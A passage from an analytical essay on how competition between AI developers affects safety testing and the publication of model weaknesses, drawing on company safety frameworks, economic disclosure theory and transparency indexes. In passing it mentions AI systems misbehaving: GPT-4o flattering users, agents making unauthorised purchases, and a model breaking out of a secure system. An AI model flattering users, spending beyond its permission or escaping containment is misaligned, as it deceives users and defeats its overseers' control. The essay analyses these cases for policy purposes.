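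| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic implies that it will pause | No general promise to pause |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its own | Anthropic promises the strongest safeguards only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by a hostile state | Anthropic's own future commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
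| AI that can do AI research | Anthropic must argue in writing that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation that every developer make a strong argument for safety once AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Publication | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

The old promise was weaker than many readers thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, and that Anthropic did not correct people who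 thought they were binding. Version 3.0 kept the safeguards Anthropic already had.

An appendix lists three situations in which rivals affect what Anthropic will do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are as strong. If one competitor finds a much better precaution that costs no more than Anthropic's own, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

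None of these requires a delay in a close race against one careless rival, the situation that worried Anthropic enough to change the policy. The first resembles the leader's position in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic later clarified in its list of updates that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks best (Anthropic, 2026).

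Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. If it stopped for six months to build better safeguards while two rivals carried on, the public would still face the rivals' models. The most cautious company would have fallen behind, with no leading model to study, less money for safety research and less say in how governments regulate AI. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". American companies and officials make the same argument about China.

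The argument holds only if the company making it is more careful than its rivals, which any developer can believe about itself. It is also much stronger against a six-month pause than against two more weeks of testing, which would rarely make a company lose its lead. Williams and Freund point out that the public loses a warning that might have pushed governments to act. A pause by a leading developer would have been believable because the developer was giving something up. They still came to see the new policy more favourably, because they thought it better to admit to a constraint than to leave in place a promise that the company would probably break.

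### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added a similar clause. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". In its announcement, the company attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

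These conditions are stricter than simply allowing OpenAI to follow the worst competitor, and outsiders should learn if OpenAI uses the clause because it has promised to announce this publicly. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework and tightening its safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

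A company has little reason to write such a clause unless it expects competition to make following its own rules a disadvantage. Both frameworks are therefore direct evidence of the incentive, and stronger than an anonymous complaint because each company's leaders approved the wording. They don't show that testing fell, because the clauses mainly concern what a developer does after its tests find a danger. A company could test for just as long as before and then release the model with weaker safeguards, or it could never use the clause.

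Relaxing the consequences of a test result might improve the tests. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company into very costly safeguards or a pause, so it had a reason not to find out. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications for the change. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. A sceptic would say that the company dropped the threshold because its models were getting close to it. Anthropic could reply, without contradicting the sceptic, that punishing honest findings produces bad evidence.

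Some changes to the frameworks affected testing itself. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full rounds of tests from three months to six. It had finished one round three days late, and said that the extra days had allowed better elicitation and that the longer interval would prevent rushed work. The company's own schedule, rather than a rival's launch, was causing the hurry, and less frequent testing may have been deeper. OpenAI's 2025 update, by contrast, reduced the testing the company required of itself. Critics objected that it made testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI may still have run those tests, and the criticism does not establish that competition was the reason for the change.

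### Customers who pay for reliability

Some people think that competition already rewards careful companies, or would if they understood their own interests. Mowshowitz argues that AI developers underinvest in alignment so badly that moving staff and money into it would benefit the companies themselves. Capabilities might advance a little more slowly, but more customers would trust the products, and sales would rise.

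Business customers make this more plausible. A person whose chatbot gives a bad answer can ask again, but a company that lets an AI agent make payments or change its software may lose money or data before anyone notices. That gives the company good reason to wait a month for a more dependable model, or to change suppliers after an accident. OpenAI told shareholders in August 2026 that its revenue from businesses had overtaken its revenue from ChatGPT, according to TNW. If reliability decides who wins business contracts, a developer that skimps on testing makes it easier for rivals to win them.

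Safety practices can also spread by imitation. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and Anthropic has now promised to try to match any rival's precaution that is better than its own and costs no more. A developer that finds a cheap and effective test could raise the standard for several others.

However, Mowshowitz gives no sales figures, and companies with billions at stake would probably have noticed if caution were so profitable. They could be wrong about their own interests, especially in such a young market. Customers also have much less reason to reward a developer for finding dangers to other people (see the second section).

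### Agreements to slow down together

If competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone, a common rule could help all of them. Amodei set out a plan for slower development in September 2026, during the debate after Coxon's resignation. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". Huang argued that unsafe laboratories should be shut down, and that companies already face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do. Nvidia supplies most of the chips used to train these models, so a general slowdown would hurt its sales.

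At the end of the month, the White House gathered the heads of the largest companies. In the resulting White House Accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to "self-police", as Tom's Hardware put it. The promise is not binding, and according to InternetUA it looked hastily written.

In the two-developer example from the second section, a company that secretly cuts its testing from four weeks to one gains 21, whether or not the other company does the same. A voluntary accord would work in that example only if a company that broke it expected to lose more than 21, for instance in customers or staff. Those losses would follow only if somebody found out, and outside audits could detect the breach. Even Gan, who expects the accord's audits to lower the risk somewhat, does not expect them to slow the race.

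In its safety framework, Anthropic recommends a stricter approach for the whole industry, in which outside bodies would decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. In the shorter term, independent auditors or standards organisations might review the arguments under voluntary schemes.

A binding version would change developers' incentive to test, because they would need convincing evidence about their safeguards before going ahead with a more capable model. Good testing would then help them move faster instead of slowing them down. They would also badly want the tests to come out well, which is a reason to have someone else run them.

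### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from various countries in late 2025. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 AI risks over the following five years, and estimated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

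The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from competition was 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Average ratings for the five most severe risks differed by only 0.05 points, so their exact ranking means little.

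The experts expected "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from competition to about 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk. This suggests they considered the problem fairly tractable. But the study described the precautions in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined different ones. In that sentence, companies and governments also make an effort to reduce the risks, which competition is supposed to discourage, so part of the reduction may come from assuming that they had already overcome the pressure.

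The study is weaker evidence on testing than its size suggests. It defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". Because that definition already linked racing to unsafe releases, the experts were rating how bad the consequences would be. The definition also covered rivalry between states, so some experts may have been thinking of military competition rather than product launches.

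When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competition was not in the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Many panel members were also co-authors of the paper, and one co-author, The Anh Han, helped run the race experiment in the second section. The panel's agreement that races are dangerous is therefore partly the opinion of people who study races, rather than independent confirmation of their findings.

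## What economic theory predicts about disclosing weaknesses

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers will reveal the quality of their products even if the law doesn't require it, because buyers treat silence as bad news. By this argument, an AI developer has a reason to publish its model's faults voluntarily, even though doing so seems to help its rivals. But later economists found that a seller that has to publish whatever it finds may choose not to look.

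### Why buyers distrust silence

Suppose many developers sell AI models whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its model's quality and can prove it for free, and customers pay what they expect a model to be worth. If no developer publishes proof, every model sells for the average, 50. Developers with models above 50 therefore publish. Customers then know that the silent developers' models are between 0 and 50, and pay only 25 for them. Developers with models above 25 now publish too, then those above 12.5, and so on, until only the developer with the worst model has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling.

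Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that unravelling does not need competition. In his example, a monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples and can say little about the contents but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer expects exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer expects a box with no label to be empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but not falsify it. Buyers assume the worst about anything he leaves out, so he does best by disclosing everything.

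Unravelling stops early if publishing is costly. Suppose it costs 10. A developer of quality *q* gets *q* − 10 by publishing. If everyone below *q* stays silent, silent models sell for their average, *q*/2. Publishing and staying silent earn the same when *q* is 20, so developers below 20 stay silent and customers pay 10 for their models. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces this result to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982). Jovanovic also found that when cost is the only reason for silence, forcing everyone to publish is wasteful.

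### Whether the assumptions fit AI developers

The argument assumes that buyers can check a seller's claims, notice when the seller discloses nothing, and know that the seller has the facts. It also assumes that disclosure costs little. Dranove and Jin list several more assumptions, including that buyers will pay for any improvement in quality.

Outsiders with access to a released AI model can check a developer's published results by rerunning public benchmarks, but they cannot repeat a test on an unreleased version or confirm what the company's monitors caught. Milgrom's argument also requires buyers to be able to verify a seller's claim to have reported everything it knows. A system card that describes the tests a developer ran cannot prove that the developer left nothing out.

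Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few results. The seller reports its best ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst result it reported. A developer that published its 20 best scores out of 200 would not fool readers who knew about the other 180, but few customers are likely to know about them.

When buyers cannot check a product's quality, Grossman suggests that the seller offer a warranty against a problem they can observe. A developer could promise to refund any purchase its AI agent made without permission, and customers would be suspicious of a developer that refused to make this promise. But customers who expect a full refund have less reason to write careful instructions, and the warranty would not help a third party attacked with the same model.

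Buyers can notice that a seller has withheld information only if they know what to ask. In the model in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014), a monopolist is less likely to disclose a harm when more of its customers are unaware that the harm is possible. Before April 2025, for example, few customers would have thought to ask whether GPT-4o flattered its users. People may also be too trusting when they know that information is missing. In a laboratory game by Jin, Luca and Martin, players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, according to Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*.

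Customers can reasonably assume that a large developer knows its model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, but not that it knows about rare faults or abilities that are hard to elicit. Suppose half the developers in the example have not tested their models, and customers cannot tell which half. The price *m* of a silent developer's model must equal the average quality of everyone who stays silent. That group contains all the untested developers, who average 50, and the tested ones below *m*, who average *m*/2:

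*m* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *m*/100 × *m*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *m*/100)

Developers that tested and found a quality below about 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for those that never tested. A short testing window makes this easier, because people can more readily believe that a developer doesn't know its system's quality.

Writing a system card is cheap for a company that spends billions on training. The larger risks are that disclosure will prompt lawsuits, reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and these risks may be highest for the worst faults. A developer can often reduce them by publishing how frequently a fault occurs without explaining how to trigger it.

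Unravelling should therefore work best for faults that hurt customers and are easy to measure, such as an agent making unauthorised purchases. It should work worst for misuse, because customers have little reason to pay less for a model that mainly endangers other people.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

Developers may not know their models' quality until they test them. When testing is free, a seller in this position will fail to test and disclose only if the law makes disclosure mandatory, according to *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985).

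The example shows how mandatory disclosure can discourage testing. When disclosure is voluntary, a free test cannot hurt a developer, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Customers know this, so they assume that every silent developer has tested its model and disliked the result, and the market unravels as before. When disclosure is mandatory and well enforced, customers can infer that a silent developer has not tested, so they pay it the average, 50. Testing would replace that certain 50 with a gamble worth 50 on average, so even a small testing cost or a mild dislike of risk is enough to deter the developer. Anthropic's old policy on pausing created a similar incentive.

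However, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, note that nobody in Matthews and Postlewaite's model can use the test results to make the product more valuable. That is a serious omission for AI, because developers test partly to find faults they can fix.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes information that can raise a product's value from information that only reveals its value in advance. In the paper's model, investigating costs money, and the buyer and seller start out equally ignorant. The seller has all the bargaining power, so it can charge the product's full expected value.

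Knowing in advance what a model is worth doesn't benefit society in the example, because the models are worth 50 on average whether or not anyone tests them. But a developer that can hide bad results still gains from testing. If nobody else tests, a model sells for 50 when its developer discloses no results. Half the time, the developer finds that its model is worth more than 50 and earns an extra 25 on average by disclosing this, so it would pay up to 12.5 for the test.

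Now suppose that customers who know a model is good can use it for harder work, which adds 4 to the value of the average model. A developer that has to publish its results gains 4 from testing, so it tests whenever the test costs less than its value to society. A developer that can stay silent would pay up to 16.5 for the same test. Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure leads sellers to investigate too much, and that requiring them to disclose is better.

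Too much testing may seem an odd worry in AI safety, because an extra private reason to test could be useful if a developer would otherwise ignore harm to outsiders. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) makes a related argument about sellers that cannot capture the full benefit of testing. In its model, each firm makes a different product and does not know how harmful it is. Testing costs some firms more than others, and customers cannot see that cost or whether a firm has tested. The paper begins by assuming that firms do not have to pay for any harm.

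A simple example with made-up numbers illustrates their reasoning. A developer has 100 potential customers, who value its model at anything from 0 to 100. The model is equally likely to cause each customer no harm or harm worth 40, and supplying it costs the developer nothing. The table shows the most profitable price for each belief customers might hold.

| Harm customers expect | Price | Customers who buy | Developer's profit |
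|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 20 (the average) | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 900 |

A developer that must publish its test results earns an average of 1,700 if it tests and 1,600 if it does not, so the test is worth 100 to it. A developer that can stay silent earns 2,500 after a good result and still earns 1,600 after a bad one, if customers think silent developers have not tested. Its average is 2,050, so the test is worth 450. As more developers test and hide bad results, customers become more suspicious of silence, so developers that have not tested earn less and the test becomes worth even more.

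If a test costs every developer 120, nobody tests when disclosure is mandatory, but everyone tests when it is voluntary. Customers then correctly conclude that silent developers have harmful models. The information is worth 150 to a developer and its customers together, so testing leaves them 30 better off. If the test costs 300, everyone still tests under voluntary disclosure, which leaves them 150 worse off.

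In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, some firms find testing too expensive, so firms with bad results can stay silent and look as if they never tested. Voluntary disclosure therefore leads to more testing than mandatory disclosure, but it lets firms conceal the worst findings. Either rule can be better overall, and they found no simple condition for telling which.

One argument for keeping disclosure voluntary depends on customers hearing more good news and buying products they would otherwise have avoided. That is a weak reason to let AI developers hide dangerous faults. A better reason is that a developer that tests in private can also fix the faults it finds, though it might not bother if nobody else will know about them.

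Developers often suspect a fault before they test for it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Bar-Gill and Porat show how such suspicions change the effects of a duty to disclose, using the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house. If owners must disclose a surveyor's findings, those with the strongest suspicions, who most need a survey, avoid getting one so that buyers will mistake their houses for better ones. Some owners of good houses then pay for unnecessary surveys to distinguish their houses from these.

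Bar-Gill and Porat also point out that disclosure is no longer voluntary if a buyer can ask whether the seller investigated and got bad news, and the law requires a truthful answer. A government or large company buying AI could ask a developer this question.

### Duties to test and liability for harm

A law could require both testing and publication. Polinsky and Shavell write that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if regulators could control testing perfectly, because it could no longer discourage firms from testing. But actual rules require only limited testing. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

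A regulator could similarly require 20 working days of testing for each major AI model. Requiring effort would be much harder, because a developer could run every test on the list with poor elicitation and truthfully publish that it found nothing.

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, so it cannot avoid paying by not looking for faults. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers who are sure of compensation stop caring about the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. Firms still have a reason to test, because knowing the likely damages helps them set prices. If customers can take precautions, a firm may want to publish bad news. For example, a developer that had to refund its agent's unauthorised purchases would want customers to know that the agent made fewer of them when it had a policy telling it to stop and ask. Strict liability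 gives weaker protection against catastrophes that a developer could not afford to pay for.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms take just enough care to avoid paying, so the earlier problem returns. But the model covers only carelessness in making the product. If courts also treated a failure to test as careless, negligence law would create something close to a duty to test, and judges would have to decide how much testing a developer should have done.

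Punishing companies for withholding results is not a simple solution either. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that sellers disclose less often when the damages for withholding information rise or when sellers are more likely to get caught. This is likely because buyers who expect compensation are willing to pay a silent seller more.

### Transparency between rivals

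A developer's rivals also read its system cards. In the shared-disaster example from the second section, each developer prefers to test for four weeks if the other does, and for one week if the other does not. Suppose developer A thinks B will test for four weeks with probability *x*. A's expected payoff is 35*x* − 40(1 − *x*) from testing for four weeks and 20*x* − 10(1 − *x*) from testing for one. Four weeks is better only if *x* is more than two-thirds. If A puts the probability at 60%, it tests for one week, although both developers would be better off testing for four. Evidence that raised A's estimate to 70% would change its decision.

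The same evidence would not help in the original prisoner's dilemma, where each developer does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. A system card published on release day describes tests that are already over, so it can reassure a rival only about the next round. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy undermines restraint is consistent with this.

Publication can also show a developer how far behind it is. A developer that can save three weeks by cutting its testing from four weeks to one could overtake a rival that is two weeks ahead. If the rival is ten weeks ahead, cutting tests will not win the race, so the developer has less reason to do it. The leader may respond too, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model it drops precautions to stay ahead of a close rival. Developers could limit this effect by publishing how they tested without giving scores for ability, but some faults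 also reveal ability. For example, rivals who read that a model broke out of a secure system also learn how well it can hack.

Competing companies may all prefer that nobody disclose weaknesses. Dranove and Jin describe a model by Board in which two competing sellers both stay silent, even though disclosure is free, because letting buyers compare their products clearly would force them to compete harder on price. They also explain that cigarette makers had reason to keep quiet about long-term harm, even if their own brand was less harmful, because disclosing it would reduce demand for all cigarettes. An AI developer that published how often its agents misbehaved might similarly make customers wary of every company's agents.

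Companies can also expose each other's faults. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) shows that firms have a reason to test rivals' products for safety violations if they can get those products blocked from sale. Relying on rivals works well when a moderate number of firms compete and they have strong brands and high-quality products, which roughly describes the leading AI developers. Testing by a regulator can discourage firms from checking each other and make them less careful about complying. But AI developers would need a clear standard to test against and a regulator able to block a model. They also usually couldn't test a rival's model until it was released.

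## What developers publish about their models' limitations

Economic theory gives developers reasons both to publish their models' faults and to keep quiet about them. Audits of the documents that developers release show which reasons prevail in practice. The best-known audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude.) The average company scored 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Most of the fall in 2025 had causes other than increased secrecy.

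### How a company earns a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point or nothing. Every indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. One requires the developer to have tested the model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out, so a developer that publishes the same results a month later earns no point for it.

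Two researchers independently score each company and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. Companies see their draft scores and can correct them or supply more information, which raised the average score by 9.7 points.

Most of the indicators cover subjects that have little to do with limitations, such as training data, energy, working conditions and who uses the model. A figure for water use counts as much as a risk test. Ten indicators deal directly with risks and safeguards against them, and the last column of this table shows each company's total points on those ten.

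| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Risks and safeguards, out of 10 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | 0 |
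| xAI | – | 14 | 0 |

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second overall with twice OpenAI's score, but OpenAI did much better on risks and safeguards. The overall score is therefore of little use to someone who wants to know what could go wrong with a model.

### Why the average fell

The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and about 11 of those 17 points came from changes in which companies were scored. The five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5. The other 6 points or so came from lower scores at the nine companies covered in both years, whose average fell from 55 to 49.

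Even those 6 points may not mean that the companies published less, because the researchers also rewrote the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones. Some indicators became harder to meet. A company could once earn a point by saying its language model could generate text, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier, since a company can now earn a point by saying which supplier holds the missing information.

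Transparency scores also vary with who writes the report. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reports that 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write their own transparency reports, compared with 30% in 2025. When a company declined, the researchers could still score it from its public documents. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25.

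Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably explains part of Mistral's 37-point drop. Another part reflects a real change, because anyone could download Mistral's 2024 flagship model but not its 2025 one. Companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general. On six indicators that depend on things a company has to make public anyway, such as a change log, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

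The headline fall is therefore weak evidence that the industry became more secretive. Seven of the nine companies scored lower, but IBM and Writer improved substantially. The 2025 results were still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered the Index in October 2026.

### What companies published when asked, and later withdrew

In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already made public. The next year they asked companies to submit their own reports on the indicators. All 14 that took part published something new, on an average of 16.6 indicators each, according to Stanford CRFM (2024). These additions produced much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. The result is encouraging because a polite request and a public ranking take little effort, and it suggests that companies had kept quiet about some facts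 only because nobody had pressed them. Some of the new information revealed little, such as several companies' clarification that they had not used human workers to create training data.

Some developers later disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful output that Llama 2 was supposed to avoid, but Wan and colleagues found no such list for Llama 4, and Meta published no technical report for that model.

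OpenAI also disclosed less about how it handles misuse. GPT-4's system card explained how reviewers and automated systems worked together to catch users who broke the rules, and when the company would warn, suspend or ban them. Wan and colleagues found much less in o3's card, which noted that the model could refuse to use its image generator if a request might break OpenAI's policies. These withdrawals are better evidence of declining openness than the average score, because readers can compare the old disclosures with the new ones. But the researchers chose them as examples, so they don't show how common such withdrawals are.

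Companies have commercial and security reasons for withholding information. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help rivals work out its methods, and that details of its training data could help attackers poison that data. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. IBM earned every available point on how it built its model, which shows that a company can publish all this and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and a developer that spends far more on a leading model has more to protect.

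Protecting trade secrets is a weaker excuse for withholding a model's faults, since a rival can seldom learn how to train a better model from a failure rate. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are more worried about lawsuits. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which help sell the product. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results on time.

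If the unravelling argument from the previous section is right, companies should disclose more when their customers know what to ask. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did score much higher, averaging 68 against 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions. But only four companies were business-focused, and their lead was largest on training data and computing power. Stanford's centre also has partnerships with Google and IBM, although Wan and colleagues say these did not affect the scores.

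### What 186 release reports left out

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at many more models but fewer topics. They read the reports that developers published with 186 model releases, along with 248 later sources, mostly studies and rankings by outsiders. For each of seven topics, they gave a report 0 if it contained nothing on the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

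| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |
| Financial cost | 54% |
| Environmental cost | 59% |
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 65% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Privacy | 83% |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% |

Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards to show whether a model works worse for some groups. Six years later, about two-thirds of release reports had no information on this.

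Release reports from industry scored an average of 0.56 across the seven topics, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. The comparison favors the outsiders because the researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a study that didn't cover bias would not have counted toward the bias score. A company's report counted whatever it covered, and got a 0 for every topic it left out. Outsiders fill some of the gaps, but they can't know how much electricity a training run used or what a company paid its moderators unless the company tells them.

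Reporting on environmental impact has clearly declined, from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. The trend for bias is less certain. The average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the next. Each quarter includes different developers and sometimes only a few models, so the averages can change even if no developer changes its reporting practices. Comparisons within one company are more reliable. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest one in the study.

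To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked for companies or non-profits that develop models. One person at a company said that evaluations often ran only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies did not report on the environment because they did not want to look bad. A third explanation was that nobody has a good test for several of these topics, and inventing one takes a lot of time.

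Ten interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the first answer matches the pattern in the table. Sensitive content gets the most attention, and an offensive chatbot embarrasses both its developer and the businesses that use it. The answer is also evidence of commercial pressure, though not necessarily of a race. The next section covers a study of Hugging Face downloads that examined whether fuller model cards win more users.

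Reuel and colleagues left out reports by METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute because those reports concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. A developer that moved staff from measuring bias to measuring hacking ability would look less open in this study, even if its system card became longer and more alarming.

### Late and missing reports

People who adopt a model on its first day can't take into account limitations published later. In 2025, developers released several major models before publishing their documentation. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Before then, the company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model's safety and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

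xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published a model card on August 20. Between those dates, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company on safety, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but the public had no results to look at. OpenAI published no system card at all for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, because it did not consider it a frontier model.

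OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if a model is weaker than others the company has already tested and documented. It is also convenient, because OpenAI decides which models count as "frontier", just as Google decides which count as "experimental". The "experimental" label makes little difference to someone already using the model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model at the time.

Google and xAI both said they had tested their models before launch, and a late card does not prove otherwise. But outsiders had to take that on trust for weeks, and they could not tell whether the companies had finished interpreting the results when they decided to release. In a race, a careful report is easy to postpone because customers can use the model without it, but none of the three companies gave competition as the reason.

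### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers testing as well as publication. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and those for the two areas most relevant to this section.

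| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

No company earned a higher grade for assessing risks than for sharing information. This may mean that the leading developers are more willing to write about safety than to work on it. The grades support this only loosely, because "information sharing" includes a company's stance on regulation, whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

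The failing grades for risk assessment are also ambiguous. They could mean that a company does not test for dangerous abilities, or that it tests and keeps the results to itself. The experts used only public documents and survey answers, and of the four companies that failed, only Z.ai had answered the survey. Customers cannot tell which case applies, though the two call for different remedies.

The experts found that xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to its release decisions. They rated OpenAI's risk assessment the best because the company ran a wider range of tests and worked with various outside testers. They gave Anthropic the highest grade for information sharing. That grade only partly matches the Transparency Index, where Anthropic disclosed almost nothing about how it built its model.

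Compared with the previous edition, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower overall grades, and only Meta received a higher one. The institute kept 35 of its indicators and added two, so this comparison is fairer than the one between the 2024 and 2025 Transparency Indexes. The grades are harder to check because the individual experts' grades are confidential. Each expert also decided how much weight to give each indicator, so a different panel might have graded differently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had replaced it. That conclusion rests mainly on the weakened promises to pause described in the section on company policies, not on evidence that companies were testing less.

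The evidence also predates the attack on Hugging Face and the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the grades don't reflect how OpenAI handled either.

### Whether the tests support the conclusions

A system card usually contains test results and a conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. Auditors can award points for both without checking whether the conclusion follows from the results.

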